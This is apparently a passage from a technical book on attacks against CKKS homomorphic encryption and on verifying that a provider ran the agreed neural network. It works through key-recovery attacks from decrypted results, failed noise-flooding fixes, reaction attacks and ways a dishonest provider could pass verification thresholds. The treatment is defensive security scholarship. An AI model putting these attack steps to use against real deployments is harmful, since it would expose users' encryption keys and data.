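A private inference under CKKS ends when the user decrypts the scores. Anyone else who sees the last digits of those scores may be able to calculate the secret key from the encryption error. Li and Micciancio (2021), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, showed that recovering the key takes little more than solving linear equations.

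### Solving for the key

Single numbers are enough to show the idea. Let all calculations be modulo 97, and let the secret key be s = 5. To encrypt the message m = 30, the user picks a random number a = 12, adds an error e = 2, and computes

b = 12 × 5 + 30 + 2 = 92.

The ciphertext (a, b) is (12, 92), and decryption subtracts a × s from b. The user gets 92 − 60 = 32, which is close enough to 30.

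Suppose the server, which already has the ciphertext, also learns the result 32. It can then find the key without knowing the message. It computes 92 − 32 = 60, which must equal 12 × s, so the key s is 5.

An exact scheme would round the 32 to 30 before returning it. The server could then compute only 92 − 30 = 62, which equals 12 × s + e. The key would be 86 if the error were 0, 94 if it were 1, and 5 if it were 2. An attacker could try every possible value of one small error, but a real ciphertext contains thousands of unknown errors.

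In CKKS, a and s are polynomials, so one ciphertext gives as many equations as the key has unknown coefficients. The attacker sees decoded real numbers instead of the integers inside the scheme, but can re-encode them and round to the nearest integers. The attack works as long as the floating-point errors from decoding and encoding stay below one half.

Li and Micciancio tested the attack on four open-source libraries: HEAAN, Microsoft's SEAL, IBM's HElib, and PALISADE. The encrypted programs calculated the variance of 32,768 numbers and approximated the logistic and exponential functions. With most settings, the attack recovered the key in all 100 runs. Each run took between a few seconds and a minute, most of it spent generating keys and running the encrypted program. By the usual estimates, breaking the encryption directly would have taken more than 2^256 operations.

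The attack failed when the numbers inside the scheme were so large that floating-point rounding destroyed their last digits. Li and Micciancio still consider those settings insecure, because a slower attack should work in theory. More accurate software made the attack easier. PALISADE decoded results with extra precision, which helped the attacker slightly. A small rounding error in a variant of HEAAN caused more attacks to fail.

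### Who else sees the result

The attack needs both a ciphertext and its decrypted result. A hospital that decrypts a network's scores and keeps them to itself is safe from it. But if the hospital sends a puzzling score back to the company that runs the network, the company has both the ciphertext and the result, and can carry out the attack.

OpenFHE's article *Making CKKS More Secure* describes a more typical case. Several organisations encrypt their data under one public key, a server trains a model on all of it, and each organisation receives the decrypted model. Any of them could then recover the secret key and decrypt the others' data. Li and Micciancio give the example of a medical database that answers statistical queries. Even if the service checks that no answer reveals anything about a patient, the last digits of an average could reveal the secret key, which would expose every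 record.

### A stronger definition of security

The attack doesn't contradict CKKS's security proof, because the proof uses a definition of security in which the attacker never sees a decrypted result. In this standard definition, called IND-CPA (indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack), an attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, and has to tell which one it was. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than guessing.

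Li and Micciancio added decryption to the game and called the new definition IND-CPA-D. A referee secretly picks "left" or "right" at the start. The attacker can then do three things, as often as it likes and in any order:

- submit a pair of messages and receive an encryption of the left or the right one, according to the referee's pick
- ask for any supported computation on ciphertexts it has received
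- ask for the decryption of a ciphertext, which the referee grants only if the left and right messages would both lead to the same exact result.

At the end, the attacker has to say which side the referee picked. It can't submit ciphertexts it made itself, so it represents someone who watches an honest system and influences its inputs.

If decryption is exact, the third option is useless to the attacker, who could have worked out the answer alone. Li and Micciancio proved that the two definitions are equivalent for schemes that always decrypt correctly. Under CKKS, however, the answer also contains the error.

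Security also depends on how many decrypted results the user releases. For any fixed number q of at least 2, Li and Micciancio constructed an artificial scheme that is secure after q results are released but reveals its whole key after q + 1. A security claim for an approximate scheme therefore has to state how many results the user may release.

### Burying the error in noise

Noise flooding adds fresh random noise to each decrypted result before anyone else sees it. Suppose the exact result is 30,000, decryption gives 30,002, and the user adds noise with a standard deviation of one million. An observer can hardly tell whether the noise was centred on 30,002 or on 30,000. A number released with noise centred on 30,000 would reveal nothing about the key, so the number actually released reveals almost nothing about it.

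Li, Micciancio and colleagues, in *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption using Differential Privacy*, proved in 2022 that this method makes CKKS meet the stronger definition if the noise is wide enough. Let t be the largest possible error in any coordinate of the result, and let the noise have a standard deviation of g × t. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much evidence an answer gives, on average, for telling the two possible centres apart. For noise of equal width around both centres, it is the squared distance between them divided by twice the squared width, or at most

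t² / (2g²t²) = 1 / (2g²)

per coordinate. The divergence adds up over n coordinates and q answers to at most qn / (2g²), even if the attacker chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. Pinsker's inequality says that a total divergence D can improve the attacker's chances by at most √(D/2), so

loss of security ≤ √(qn) / (2g).

For n = 2^15 coordinates, q = 2^10 answers and a loss of at most 2^−20 (about one in a million), g has to be about 2^31.5. The noise then hides about 31 bits of the result, or more than nine decimal digits.

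A simpler proof would convert the divergence of each answer into a loss and then add up the losses, for a total of q√n / (2g). This would require a g of 2^36.5, and therefore another five bits. *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games* (Lee, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) presents the sharper argument in a form that the proof checker Rocq could verify. Its theorem assumes that the error never exceeds the stated bound. The paper doesn't verify a complete CKKS system, which would also need a proof for the rare cases in which the bound fails.

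### The price in precision

The target of 2^−20 is modest. Li and colleagues calculated how many bits of precision CKKS loses at stricter security levels, for up to 2^15 coordinates. They square the attacker's advantage when they count bits of security, so 64 bits corresponds to an advantage of 2^−32.

| Statistical security | 1 answer | 1,024 answers | 32,768 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 25.8 | 30.8 | 33.3 |
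| 64 bits | 41.8 | 46.8 | 49.3 |
| 128 bits | 73.8 | 78.8 | 81.3 |

Releasing 1,024 results instead of one requires only five more bits of noise, while raising security from 64 to 128 bits requires 32 more. Li and colleagues argue that fewer than the customary 128 bits of security are enough here for many applications. Encryption needs a safety margin in case computers or algorithms improve, but the limit on what flooded results reveal holds regardless of the attacker's computing power.

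Whether an application can tolerate the loss depends on the precision it needs. If a library calculates with 64 bits and the application needs 32, the remaining 32 bits have to cover both the encryption error and the flooding. That allows about 32 bits of statistical security at best, which Li and colleagues consider too low for most uses. An application that needs only 8 or 16 bits, as many neural networks do, can reach 64 or 80 bits of security. A library that calculates with 128 bits removes the problem.

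In the MNIST network from the previous section, encryption changes the scores by about 10^−7. Flooding noise 2^31.5 times as large would have a standard deviation of about 300 and hide the scores. Increasing the scaling factor reduces this noise, because each extra bit halves the encryption error and therefore the noise. Fifteen more bits would bring the noise down to about 0.01, which a network with a margin of 0.4 can easily tolerate. Those bits make the modulus longer at every level, which slows the whole computation. The error from replacing activation functions with polynomials needs no flooding, however large it is, because anyone who knows the inputs and the polynomials can calculate it without the key.

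Adding much less noise would not be safe. Li and colleagues describe an attack that compares two sets of inputs with the same exact result. One set is all zeros, and the other contains large numbers whose products cancel. Multiplication enlarges errors more when the numbers are large, so the second set's results scatter more widely, and only wide noise hides the difference. Leaving smaller terms aside, κ bits of security require at least κ/4 bits of extra noise, and κ/2 bits are enough.

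Flooding can also increase the amount of data sent when several parties hold shares of the secret key and decrypt together. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa, 2026) estimates that the noise can easily double it at 128 bits of statistical security. The paper's protocol cancels the encryption error during joint decryption, so it needs only a little noise. However, it can only compute averages, and it assumes that all parties follow the protocol.

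### Noise of the wrong size

The bound on the loss depends on t, the worst-case error. Engineers are tempted to use a smaller value in its place, because actual errors are usually far below the worst case and every bit of noise reduces precision.

PALISADE estimated the error in each result and added noise to match. CKKS stores complex numbers, so if all the data are real, anything in the imaginary parts after decryption must be error, and the library based its estimate on these parts. Li and colleagues broke this method with the formula x² − y. It gives 0 for x = 0 and y = 0, and also for x = 100 and y = 10,000, but the larger inputs cause a larger error and therefore more noise. In their test, the released values were around 0.00000002 for the first pair and 0.000003 for the second, so an observer could tell which pair the user had encrypted. This attack reveals information about the data,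 not the key, but it shows that the amount of noise must not depend on anything secret.

OpenFHE used the multiplier from the security proof but applied it to an average-case estimate of the error. Independent errors partly cancel, so the estimated error of a sum of k ciphertexts grows only with √k. If an attacker adds k copies of the same ciphertext, the errors don't cancel and the total error grows with k.

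Suppose a fresh ciphertext of zero has an error of 2, the library estimates a typical error of 3, and the added noise is 1,000 times the estimate. If an attacker adds together a trillion copies of this ciphertext, the true error is 2 trillion, but the library estimates 3 million and adds noise of about 3 billion. The attacker divides the released number by a trillion and gets 2, give or take 0.003. Rounding this gives the exact error, which reveals the key. The sum takes only about 40 additions, because each one can double the current total.

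In 2024, Guo, Nabokov and colleagues carried out this attack on OpenFHE with 2^57 copies (*Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures*). They recovered the key in all 100 trials, from a single released result each time. Preparing the ciphertext took 2.7 seconds, and calculating the key took about a minute. They had to build the library with its 128-bit option because the error became too large for the default 64 bits. Increasing the multiplier only delays the attack, since the attacker can add more copies, but a worst-case error bound prevents it.

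Guo and colleagues also defeated a proposal to derive the noise from the ciphertext. The proposal was meant to stop an attacker from requesting the same decryption many times and averaging the noise away. But the attacker can request decryptions of twice the ciphertext, three times the ciphertext and so on. Each multiple gets different noise, so the attacker can divide the results by 2, 3 and so on, then average them. This would take millions of decryptions against HElib. A limit on the number of decryptions therefore has to apply to the key as a whole, not to each ciphertext.

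### When an exact scheme makes a mistake

Rounding the decrypted result before releasing it seems to avoid revealing the key. Li and Micciancio suggested this as a promising direction, because if the user rounds off every digit that the error could have changed, decryption becomes exact and the ordinary definition of security is enough. For a classifier, the user could release only the predicted label, such as "cat".

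The argument requires that rounding practically never goes wrong. Exact schemes have the same requirement, and Cheon, Choe and colleagues showed in 2024 that popular implementations didn't meet it. Their developers had allowed a small but noticeable chance of wrong decryption, often relying on average-case estimates, and an attacker can make these failures much more likely.

The exact scheme in the section on rounding stored the message 42 as 420,000 and decrypted correctly as long as the noise stayed below 5,000. Suppose an attacker has an encryption of 0 with an unknown noise of 3. Adding 1,666 copies together gives a noise of 4,998, which still decrypts to 0, but one more copy raises the noise to 5,001 and changes the result to 1. From this change, the attacker learns that the original noise is 3, which turns an equation with an unknown error into an exact one. A library designed on the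 assumption that errors cancel would estimate the noise in this sum at only about 120 and allow the computation.

Cheon and colleagues used decryption failures to recover keys from OpenFHE's implementation of BFV, an exact scheme for integers. Their attack doesn't contradict Li and Micciancio's proof of equivalence, which assumes that decryption is correct except with negligible probability. The remedy is to choose parameters that make the probability of failure negligible even for the worst computation an attacker could request.

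Releasing only the winning class may also leak information about the key. If the encryption error is less than half the margin between the top two scores, it can't change the label, so the label reveals nothing about the key. But an attacker who can choose the inputs may find one where two classes are almost tied and the error determines the label. One such label reveals far less than a full list of scores, but an attacker could learn more by combining many of them.

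### Security for one application

The general definition lets the attacker choose any computation the scheme supports, so it requires large parameters. In 2024, Alexandru and colleagues, who include Micciancio and an OpenFHE developer, proposed an application-aware definition. Whoever builds the application first specifies which computations it will run and on what range of inputs, and the parameters have to be secure only for those. They argue that the attacks on OpenFHE misused the library, because the attackers estimated the noise for one computation and then ran a different one.

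That describes one of Guo and colleagues' experiments, in which the user estimated the noise for about 15 additions and the attacker performed the equivalent of 2^45. In their main experiment, they used the same function for the estimate and the attack. The estimate was still too low, because it was calculated as if the errors were independent, but the attacker's inputs were all copies of one ciphertext. An application-aware definition would therefore require the specification to state whether inputs may repeat.

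The narrower definition suits a company that runs one fixed network on its own servers. It offers little protection when outsiders can submit programs, unless something stops them from running a computation outside the specification. A server operator who wants the key has a strong incentive to run such a computation.

### What the libraries offer

The libraries reacted quickly to Li and Micciancio's attack. According to OpenFHE, PALISADE had a fix ready before the paper appeared. The protections differ greatly, as the accounts by Li and colleagues (2022) and Guo and colleagues (2024) show.

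| Library | Protection for shared results | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| HElib (2022) | Adds noise as large as the worst-case error bound | By default g is only 1, too small for the proof |
| HEAAN (2022) | Separate decryption function with adjustable noise | The developer has to calculate the amount |
| Lattigo (2022) | Separate decryption function that rounds | The developer has to choose the precision |
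| PALISADE (2022) | Noise based on the measured error | The amount of noise reveals information about the inputs |
| OpenFHE (2024) | Noise based on a trial run, with the multiplier from the proof | The estimate is not a worst-case bound |
| SEAL (2024) | None; users must not share results | No support for applications that have to share them |

None of these settings gave a developer proven security without further work. Defaults can change with any release, so a developer should look up the decryption mode, the multiplier and the source of the error estimate in the installed version's documentation.

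### A client that rejects bad results

A user can give away the key by reacting to the decrypted numbers, even without showing them to anyone. The overflows described in the previous section can turn a result into nonsense, so it's sensible for the user's software to check whether the scores are in a plausible range and ask the server to retry if they aren't. But that request reveals to the server that the check failed.

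Bian, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity*, recovered complete keys from this single bit of information. Their attack works if three conditions hold together:

- the client decrypts ciphertexts that the server supplies
- it checks whether the decrypted values are within a permitted range
- the server can observe the outcome, for instance through a retry, an error message or a broken connection.

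The server also needs certain public keys that let it rearrange the numbers inside a ciphertext. Clients normally publish these keys when the computation includes bootstrapping, as it usually does for deep encrypted networks.

The attack starts from the user's public key, which is essentially an encryption of zero. In the toy scheme modulo 97, with the secret key 5, it could be the pair (12, 62), because 12 × 5 + 2 = 62. If the server replaces 12 with 2, the pair decrypts to

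62 − 2 × 5 = 52,

which is ten times the secret key plus the error of 2. Without knowing the key, the server has made a ciphertext that contains it.

In CKKS, the server next moves each coefficient of the secret key to its own position in the list of encrypted numbers. Coefficients are usually −1, 0 or 1. The server multiplies one position by 4 and all the others by 0, and sends the result to the client. If the permitted range is −1 to 1, the client accepts a coefficient of 0 but rejects 1 or −1, which have become 4 or −4. For each coefficient that isn't 0, the server subtracts 4 from the result and sends it again. A coefficient of 1 gives 0, which the client accepts, and a coefficient of −1 gives −8, which it rejects.

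Recovering a key with N = 2^16 coefficients, two-thirds of them nonzero, takes about 109,000 queries. Each query returns one bit, so this is within about 5% of the minimum. In experiments with the Lattigo library, the attack at this size took 142 minutes on a single processor thread. Across five parameter settings, the attack recovered the key in all 160 runs, without a wrong answer in more than 3 million queries.

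Some systems use sparse keys, in which almost all coefficients are 0. The server can then test many positions at once and repeatedly halve any group that the client rejects. Locating the 128 nonzero coefficients in a key of 65,536 took 1,801 queries. Finding their signs required no further queries, because a lattice calculation recovers them from the public key in about 25 minutes.

Before sending each query, the server adds a fresh encryption of zero to it, so no two queries look related. It can even add the query to a genuine result the client expects.

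Noise flooding doesn't prevent this attack. It protects against tiny errors in honest ciphertexts, but the server sends a forged ciphertext whose decrypted value is four times the permitted maximum. Noise strong enough to hide a value that large would also make the client reject honest results. The IND-CPA-D game doesn't cover the attack either, because the attacker in that game can't submit forged ciphertexts.

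Bian and colleagues recommend that the client respond the same way whether or not the result is valid, and handle any failure internally. If the application has to allow retries, the client can limit the number per key. It can also monitor the rejection rate, since about 60% of the queries in the attack on an ordinary key end in rejection. For a more thorough defence, the server can prove that each ciphertext came from the agreed computation, but such proofs are still slow for homomorphic encryption.

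### Can the error protect people's data?

Even an exact result can reveal something about the people whose data went into it. Differential privacy limits this by adding noise, so that the released result would have been almost as likely if any one person's data had been different. CKKS results already contain noise, so Tabitha Ogilvie investigated whether that noise could provide this protection on its own.

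The main obstacle, as Ogilvie found, is that the error depends on the data. Proofs of differential privacy normally assume noise that is independent of the inputs. When computing x² − y, for example, the size of the error alone reveals which inputs the user encrypted.

Encryption errors can also be too small to hide one person's contribution. In an average of 1,000 values between 0 and 1, one person can change the result by 0.001, which is ten thousand times larger than an encryption error of 10^−7. Engineers also try to reduce these errors, so a more accurate version of a library would weaken the privacy of an application that relied on the errors.

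Flooding noise whose width comes from a public bound is independent of the data, which makes it a better candidate. But its width is chosen to cover the encryption error, and only a separate calculation can show whether it also covers one person's influence on the result. Narasimhan (2026), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling*, adds Gaussian noise to an encrypted statistical analysis as an experiment and states that this does not guarantee differential privacy.

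Narasimhan also points out that someone who chooses the queries can often reconstruct the function behind the answers. For a linear model with 100 inputs, 101 queries are enough: one with every input set to 0, and 100 that each set a different input to 1 and the rest to 0. Together, the answers can reveal the whole model even if each one is safe for the encryption key.

### A checklist for releasing results

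- List everyone who receives decrypted values, including through logs, crash reports and support requests. If anyone other than the key holder is on the list, use a decryption mode designed for sharing.
- Release only what the recipient needs. A class label or a score with two decimals usually serves as well as a full list of scores with fifteen digits.
- Write down the permitted computations and input ranges, including whether the same ciphertext may appear more than once. Calculate a worst-case error bound from this specification and not from trial runs.
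- Decide how many results the user may release under one key, calculate the width of the noise, and check that the network's margins can tolerate it. Count every release towards the limit and change the key when it is reached.
- For exact schemes and rounded results, calculate the probability of a wrong decryption for the worst permitted computation.
- Make retries, error messages and response times independent of the decrypted values, or limit the number of visible rejections per key.
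- Assess separately what the results reveal about the model and about the people in the data.
- Run the published attack programs against the finished system. A successful attack proves that a setting is wrong, but a failed one doesn't prove that the system is secure.

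## Checking a remote computation when honest runs differ

Someone who pays a provider to run a neural network usually can't see what the provider runs. A provider can save money by substituting a smaller model or by quantising the agreed one more heavily, and honest providers make mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues cite two cases from 2025. In a comparison of providers of the language model Kimi K2, some providers' software tool calls were only 61% to 72% similar to those of the reference version. A bug in Anthropic's own service went unnoticed for weeks, although it kept the model from choosing the most likely tokens and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

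The obvious way to check a remote computation is to repeat it and compare hashes of the results. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the data changes. This works well for exact computation, but two honest runs of a neural network can differ in the last digits, and their hashes then won't match. A user can either make the runs match exactly or accept results within a tolerance.

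### Proving an exact computation

One way to force exactness is to quantise the network to integers and have the provider prove that it calculated correctly modulo a large prime. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the user can check the calculation without learning the weights.

Additions and multiplications translate directly into equations, but rounding takes extra work. In the fixed-point example in the first section, the product of 2.3 and 1.9 was stored as 286,254, and the computer then had to divide it by 256. A provider can prove this step by supplying a quotient and a remainder that satisfy

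286,254 = 256 × 1,118 + 46.

The proof must also show that the remainder is between 0 and 255. Otherwise the provider could claim a quotient of 2,000 and a remainder of −225,746, which also satisfy the equation. ReLU needs a similar range check to show which numbers are negative.

*Range-Arithmetic* (2025) builds the proof one layer at a time. The provider sends a commitment to each layer's output, which fixes the output much as a hash would, and then proves that this output follows from the layer's input. Since exact checks allow only one correct output per layer, the whole run is correct if every layer is correct.

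Proving that a network was run correctly takes far longer than running it, though the user can check the finished proof in seconds. Karvonen and colleagues report that ZKTorch, a 2025 system, took about 2,646 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B, so an answer of 100 tokens would take about three days. For Llama-2-13B, the 2024 system zkLLM took 986 seconds to generate commitments and 803 seconds to prove one pass through the model. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports proving times from tens of seconds for small image networks to tens of minutes for large language models, and memory use of up to a terabyte.

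The proof also covers only the quantised network, so the user must separately establish that this network is accurate enough to replace the original. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tries to reduce the computation needed by checking paths through the network's neurons instead of proving the whole run.

### Fixing the order of operations

The other exact method uses deterministic kernels, which are GPU routines that always add numbers in the same order. A verifier with the same kernels can repeat the run and compare the results bit by bit. Any difference is evidence of a fault or cheating, and an attacker has no error tolerance to exploit. In the Thinking Machines test described earlier, a job took about 60% longer with such kernels.

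Karvonen and colleagues point out that this works only if both sides use the same model, the same software and the same type of GPU. Customers who compare several providers can rarely insist on that. The verifier also needs the weights and enough hardware to run the model.

Standard software has settings that reduce variation between runs by fixing which routines it uses. They slowed Qwen3-8B by only 0.3% in Yao and colleagues' tests, but different types of GPU can still produce different results under these settings.

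### The sum-check protocol

Many proof systems rely on the sum-check protocol, which lets a verifier check a sum of very many terms with little work. The protocol suits neural networks well because their computations consist largely of sums.

A sum of four terms is enough to show how it works. Let

g(x, y) = x + 3y + 2xy,

where x and y can each be 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 1, 3 and 6, and the provider correctly claims that they add up to 10. The verifier then removes one variable at a time:

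- The provider adds up g over y only and sends the resulting polynomial, 4x + 3. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 3 and 7, add up to 10.
- The verifier picks a random number, say 5, and replaces x with it. The polynomial gives 23, so g(5, 0) and g(5, 1) should add up to 23. The provider sends g(5, y) = 5 + 13y, and the verifier checks that 5 + 18 = 23.
- The verifier picks another random number, say 2, for y. The second polynomial gives 31, and the verifier calculates g(5, 2) directly to confirm it.

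With 30 variables, the sum has about a billion terms, but the verifier still has to calculate g only once.

Now suppose the provider claims that the sum is 12. It needs a false polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 12, such as 6x + 3. This agrees with the true polynomial, 4x + 3, only at x = 0. If the verifier picks 5, the provider has to defend another false value, 33 instead of 23, and must keep making false claims until the verifier catches it in the last step.

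Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points. If g has v variables and degree d in each, and the verifier picks from a set S of numbers, it accepts a false claim with probability at most vd/|S|. Calculating modulo a large prime allows S to be large enough to make this probability negligible.

### Sum-check with a tolerance

*Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025; Eurocrypt 2026) adapts the protocol to real and complex numbers. The verifier allows the two sides of each check to differ by at most a tolerance δ, which shrinks from round to round, whereas the original protocol requires them to be equal.

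The approximate protocol's tolerance lets a dishonest provider reduce a large error little by little until it is small enough to pass. This would not work in the exact protocol, where a claim fails whether it is off by 2 or by 0.02.

Suppose the verifier picks numbers between 0 and 1, and the provider again claims 12 instead of 10. The false polynomial 6x + 3 is wrong by 2x. If the verifier picks 0.1, the error falls from 2 to 0.2. In the next round, the provider sends 0.1 + 3.4y instead of the true 0.1 + 3.2y, which is wrong by 0.2y. If the verifier picks 0.1 again, the error falls to 0.02. A final check that tolerates an error of 0.02 then accepts a sum that is wrong by 2. Spreading the reduction over several rounds helps a cheating provider, because the product of two random numbers between 0 and 1 is at most 0.01 about 5.6% of the time, whereas a single number is that small only 1% of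 the time.

Bitan and colleagues prove a limit that accounts for all the rounds together. If the original claim is wrong by more than Δ, then

chance of acceptance ≤ vd/|S| + 2^v × ((v + 1)δ/Δ)^(1/c),

where c is about 3d for real numbers and 2d for complex ones. The first term is the same as in the exact protocol. The second limits the chance that the error shrinks from Δ to the tolerance.

The paper's numerical example is the inner product of two lists of 2^30 numbers, which has v = 30 and d = 2. If the verifier picks from a set S of 240 complex numbers, the first term is 60/240, or 1/4. For a total of 1/2, the formula requires Δ to be about 2^132 times δ, but a sharper numerical calculation reduces this ratio to 2^111. To have an even chance of catching a claim that is off by 0.001, the verifier needs a tolerance of about 4 × 10^−37. 32-bit floating-point numbers are far too imprecise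 for this, although two additional 64-bit words per number can hold the extra 111 bits. Reducing the chance of acceptance below 2^−30 takes 227 bits and a larger S.

The protocol tolerates rounding, but the provider has to compute the proof with much higher precision than it would normally use to run a network. In return, neither side has to translate real numbers into arithmetic modulo a prime.

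Gradual cheating is a bigger problem when the provider sends the whole proof at once. In such proofs, hashes of the earlier messages replace the verifier's random picks, so a cheating provider can alter a polynomial slightly and try again until the hash gives a favourable number. With a ratio of 2^111 and 30 rounds, the error has to shrink only about 13-fold per round, and Bitan and colleagues' explicit attack achieves this roughly once in four tries. Forcing the provider to make 2^128 tries in one round would require a ratio of about 2^7,700. Bitan and colleagues conjecture that running many copies of the protocol in parallel would give the same security without extra precision.

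The proof covers a single sum. Bitan and colleagues leave an implementation and the extension to calculations with many layers, such as neural networks, to future work.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operator

TAO, a system by Yao and colleagues, checks ordinary 32-bit GPU runs and requires extra work only if someone objects to a result. It treats a network as a sequence of operators, such as matrix multiplications and activation functions. The networks tested had 1,000 to 5,000 operators.

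The model's owner publishes hashes that fix the weights and the sequence of operators, together with an error threshold for each operator. The weights themselves must be available to anyone who wants to check a run. A provider then runs the model, publishes hashes of the input and output, and puts down a deposit. During a set period, anyone can repeat the run and start a dispute if the results differ by more than the thresholds allow.

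In a dispute, the provider divides the operators into consecutive groups and commits to the numbers that pass between them. The challenger recalculates each group and names the first one whose output differs from the provider's by more than a threshold. Both sides accept the inputs to that group, so they can divide it again and continue until one operator remains. With two groups per round, this took 11 rounds for BERT-large and 13 for Qwen3-8B. With 12 groups per round, BERT-large needed about three rounds. The challenger did 0.39 to 1.24 times as much computation as a normal run.

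TAO has two tests for the remaining operator. The first calculates how large its rounding error could be. In 32-bit arithmetic, each operation has a relative rounding error of at most u = 2^−24. The error in a sum of n numbers is then at most about (n − 1)u times the sum of their absolute values, or 0.00024 times that sum for 4,096 numbers. Since rounding errors partly cancel, TAO normally uses a lower limit of about 4u√(n − 1) times the same sum, or 0.000015 times it for 4,096 numbers. This limit holds with a probability of at least 99.93%.

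The second test uses measured thresholds. Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs and four types of GPU (RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100) and compared the outputs of each operator for every pair of GPUs. They recorded percentiles of the differences, such as the median and the 99th percentile. The threshold for each percentile is three times the largest value found for any input and pair of GPUs. Using percentiles lets TAO compare outputs of different lengths. In a dispute, several independent parties rerun the operator and vote on whether the differences between their output and the provider's stay below these thresholds, so this test requires an honest majority.

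The measured errors for the two transformers were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the calculated limits. Most operators in Qwen3-8B had measured errors between 10^−6 and 10^−5 and calculated limits between 10^−3 and 10^−2. For the image network ResNet-152, the measured errors and calculated limits were both around 10^−5.

A provider that loses a dispute forfeits money from its deposit. The penalty has to be large, because most runs go unchecked. If only 5% of dishonest runs are penalized, the penalty must exceed 20 times what the provider saves by cheating.

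### Attacks that stay within the thresholds

Yao and colleagues also attacked TAO. Their attacker knew the model, the input and all the thresholds, and used gradients to find small errors that would make the model output a chosen wrong answer. It could add errors to every operator as long as each error stayed within that operator's limit.

For each input, they ranked the wrong answers by how far their scores fell below the top score, divided them into five groups, and targeted one random answer from each group. The table shows the highest success rate among the five groups.

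| Limit on the errors | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured thresholds, even when loosened threefold | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Calculated, probabilistic | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Calculated, strict worst case | 58.6% | 0% | 12.6% |

The 0% in the first row comes from 1,250 attacks per model at each setting. The measured thresholds also caused no false alarms in honest runs on 1,000 inputs. They are clearly better than the calculated limits, which leave an attacker far more room in the two transformers.

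But the attacks targeted tokens that were far behind the leading one. Qwen3-8B chooses from about 150,000 tokens, so even the closest group contained tens of thousands, and a random pick would rarely be the runner-up. In that group, failed attacks under the measured thresholds narrowed the gap by an average of 0.77 points, or 4.2%, so the typical gap was about 18 points. The attacks could probably have closed a gap of only half a point. The result shows that an attacker can't force an arbitrary token, but it doesn't rule out changes to close choices, which are common in language models. Honest differences between GPUs also change some close choices, so a check that accepts those differences can't reject every such change.

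The test networks were also ordinary. In *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference*, Zamir (2026) shows how a dishonest builder can prepare a network for a later attack by adding spare neurons whose output is always 0 in an exact run. The network still gives the same answers and passes the same tests. But each hidden layer after the first multiplies the spare values by 2, and the last layer multiplies them by about 0.15 and adds them to the scores.

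To attack a network of 20 layers, the provider puts an error of 0.001 into a spare neuron in the first layer and computes the rest exactly. The next 18 layers each double the error, bringing it to 262, and the last layer reduces it to 40. That can move a score from −20 to 20, although no layer's own computation was off by more than 0.001. The added weights look normal, and the provider can set every score to any value in that range.

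TAO's measured thresholds don't rule out this attack, because they limit the distribution of errors over an operator's whole output, not the error in each neuron. If the provider or an untrusted party built the model, the verifier also needs a bound on how much errors can grow in that network.

### Checking tokens with a shared seed

DiFR, a method by Karvonen and colleagues, tests whether a provider is running the wrong model or settings. Its main test needs only the provider's output text and the random seed. A chatbot chooses tokens using random numbers from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can predict nearly every choice.

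Many services add a random number to each token's score and choose the token with the highest total. Suppose "river" has a score of 3.10 and a random number of 0.50, and "stream" has 2.90 and 0.68. The totals are 3.60 and 3.58, so the verifier expects "river". If the provider returns "stream", the verifier records a gap of 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. A token with a total of 1.30 would give a gap of 2.30, which is unlikely to be due to rounding.

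The verifier runs the prompt and the provider's whole answer through a trusted copy of the model in one pass, which is three to five times as fast as generating the answer. Each prediction is based on the tokens the provider returned, so one harmless difference doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. The verifier then caps very large gaps, averages the gaps over a batch of tokens, and compares the average with those from honest runs.

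Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. They used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the averages separated honest from incorrect runs, counting only thresholds with at most 1% false alarms. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. For the two smaller models, it typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a milder shortcut, which stores the intermediate results for earlier tokens in 8 bits. Small deviations take more tokens to detect because over 95% of the tokens often still match the correct model's and provide no evidence.

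A simpler test measures how probable the returned text is under the correct model. A provider running a quantised model can defeat it by adjusting the temperature until the average probability matches what the correct model's own text would give. With this adjustment, the simpler test performed near chance, while DiFR still detected the quantisation.

When the honest runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B came from different types of GPU, DiFR's main test could not detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or a simulated bug that chose randomly between the top two tokens 1% of the time. It detected both problems when the provider and the verifier used the same type of GPU and the same software. Giving more weight to rare large gaps also helped.

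A second test, Activation-DiFR, compares activations. The provider uses random directions that it shares with the verifier to reduce the thousands of activations at a token to a few numbers, and sends those numbers as a fingerprint. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999. In most settings, reliably detecting 8-bit storage required fingerprints of less than one byte per token on average.

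These fingerprints show that the provider ran the right model on the text, but not that the model wrote it. A dishonest provider could write any answer and then calculate correct fingerprints for it, but this would save nothing because it would still have to run the full model.

Users can already check whether a provider is running a public model correctly by sending requests at temperature zero, which need no shared seed. This catches honest mistakes, but a dishonest provider could run the correct model only for those requests.

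### When rounding error hides an attack

DiFR and TAO both require access to the weights, which companies with proprietary models don't give to customers. AFTune, the system in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), lets the provider keep the weights by running the check in a trusted execution environment. This is an isolated area of a processor that protects programs and data even from the machine's operator, and it can prove to the customer which program it ran.

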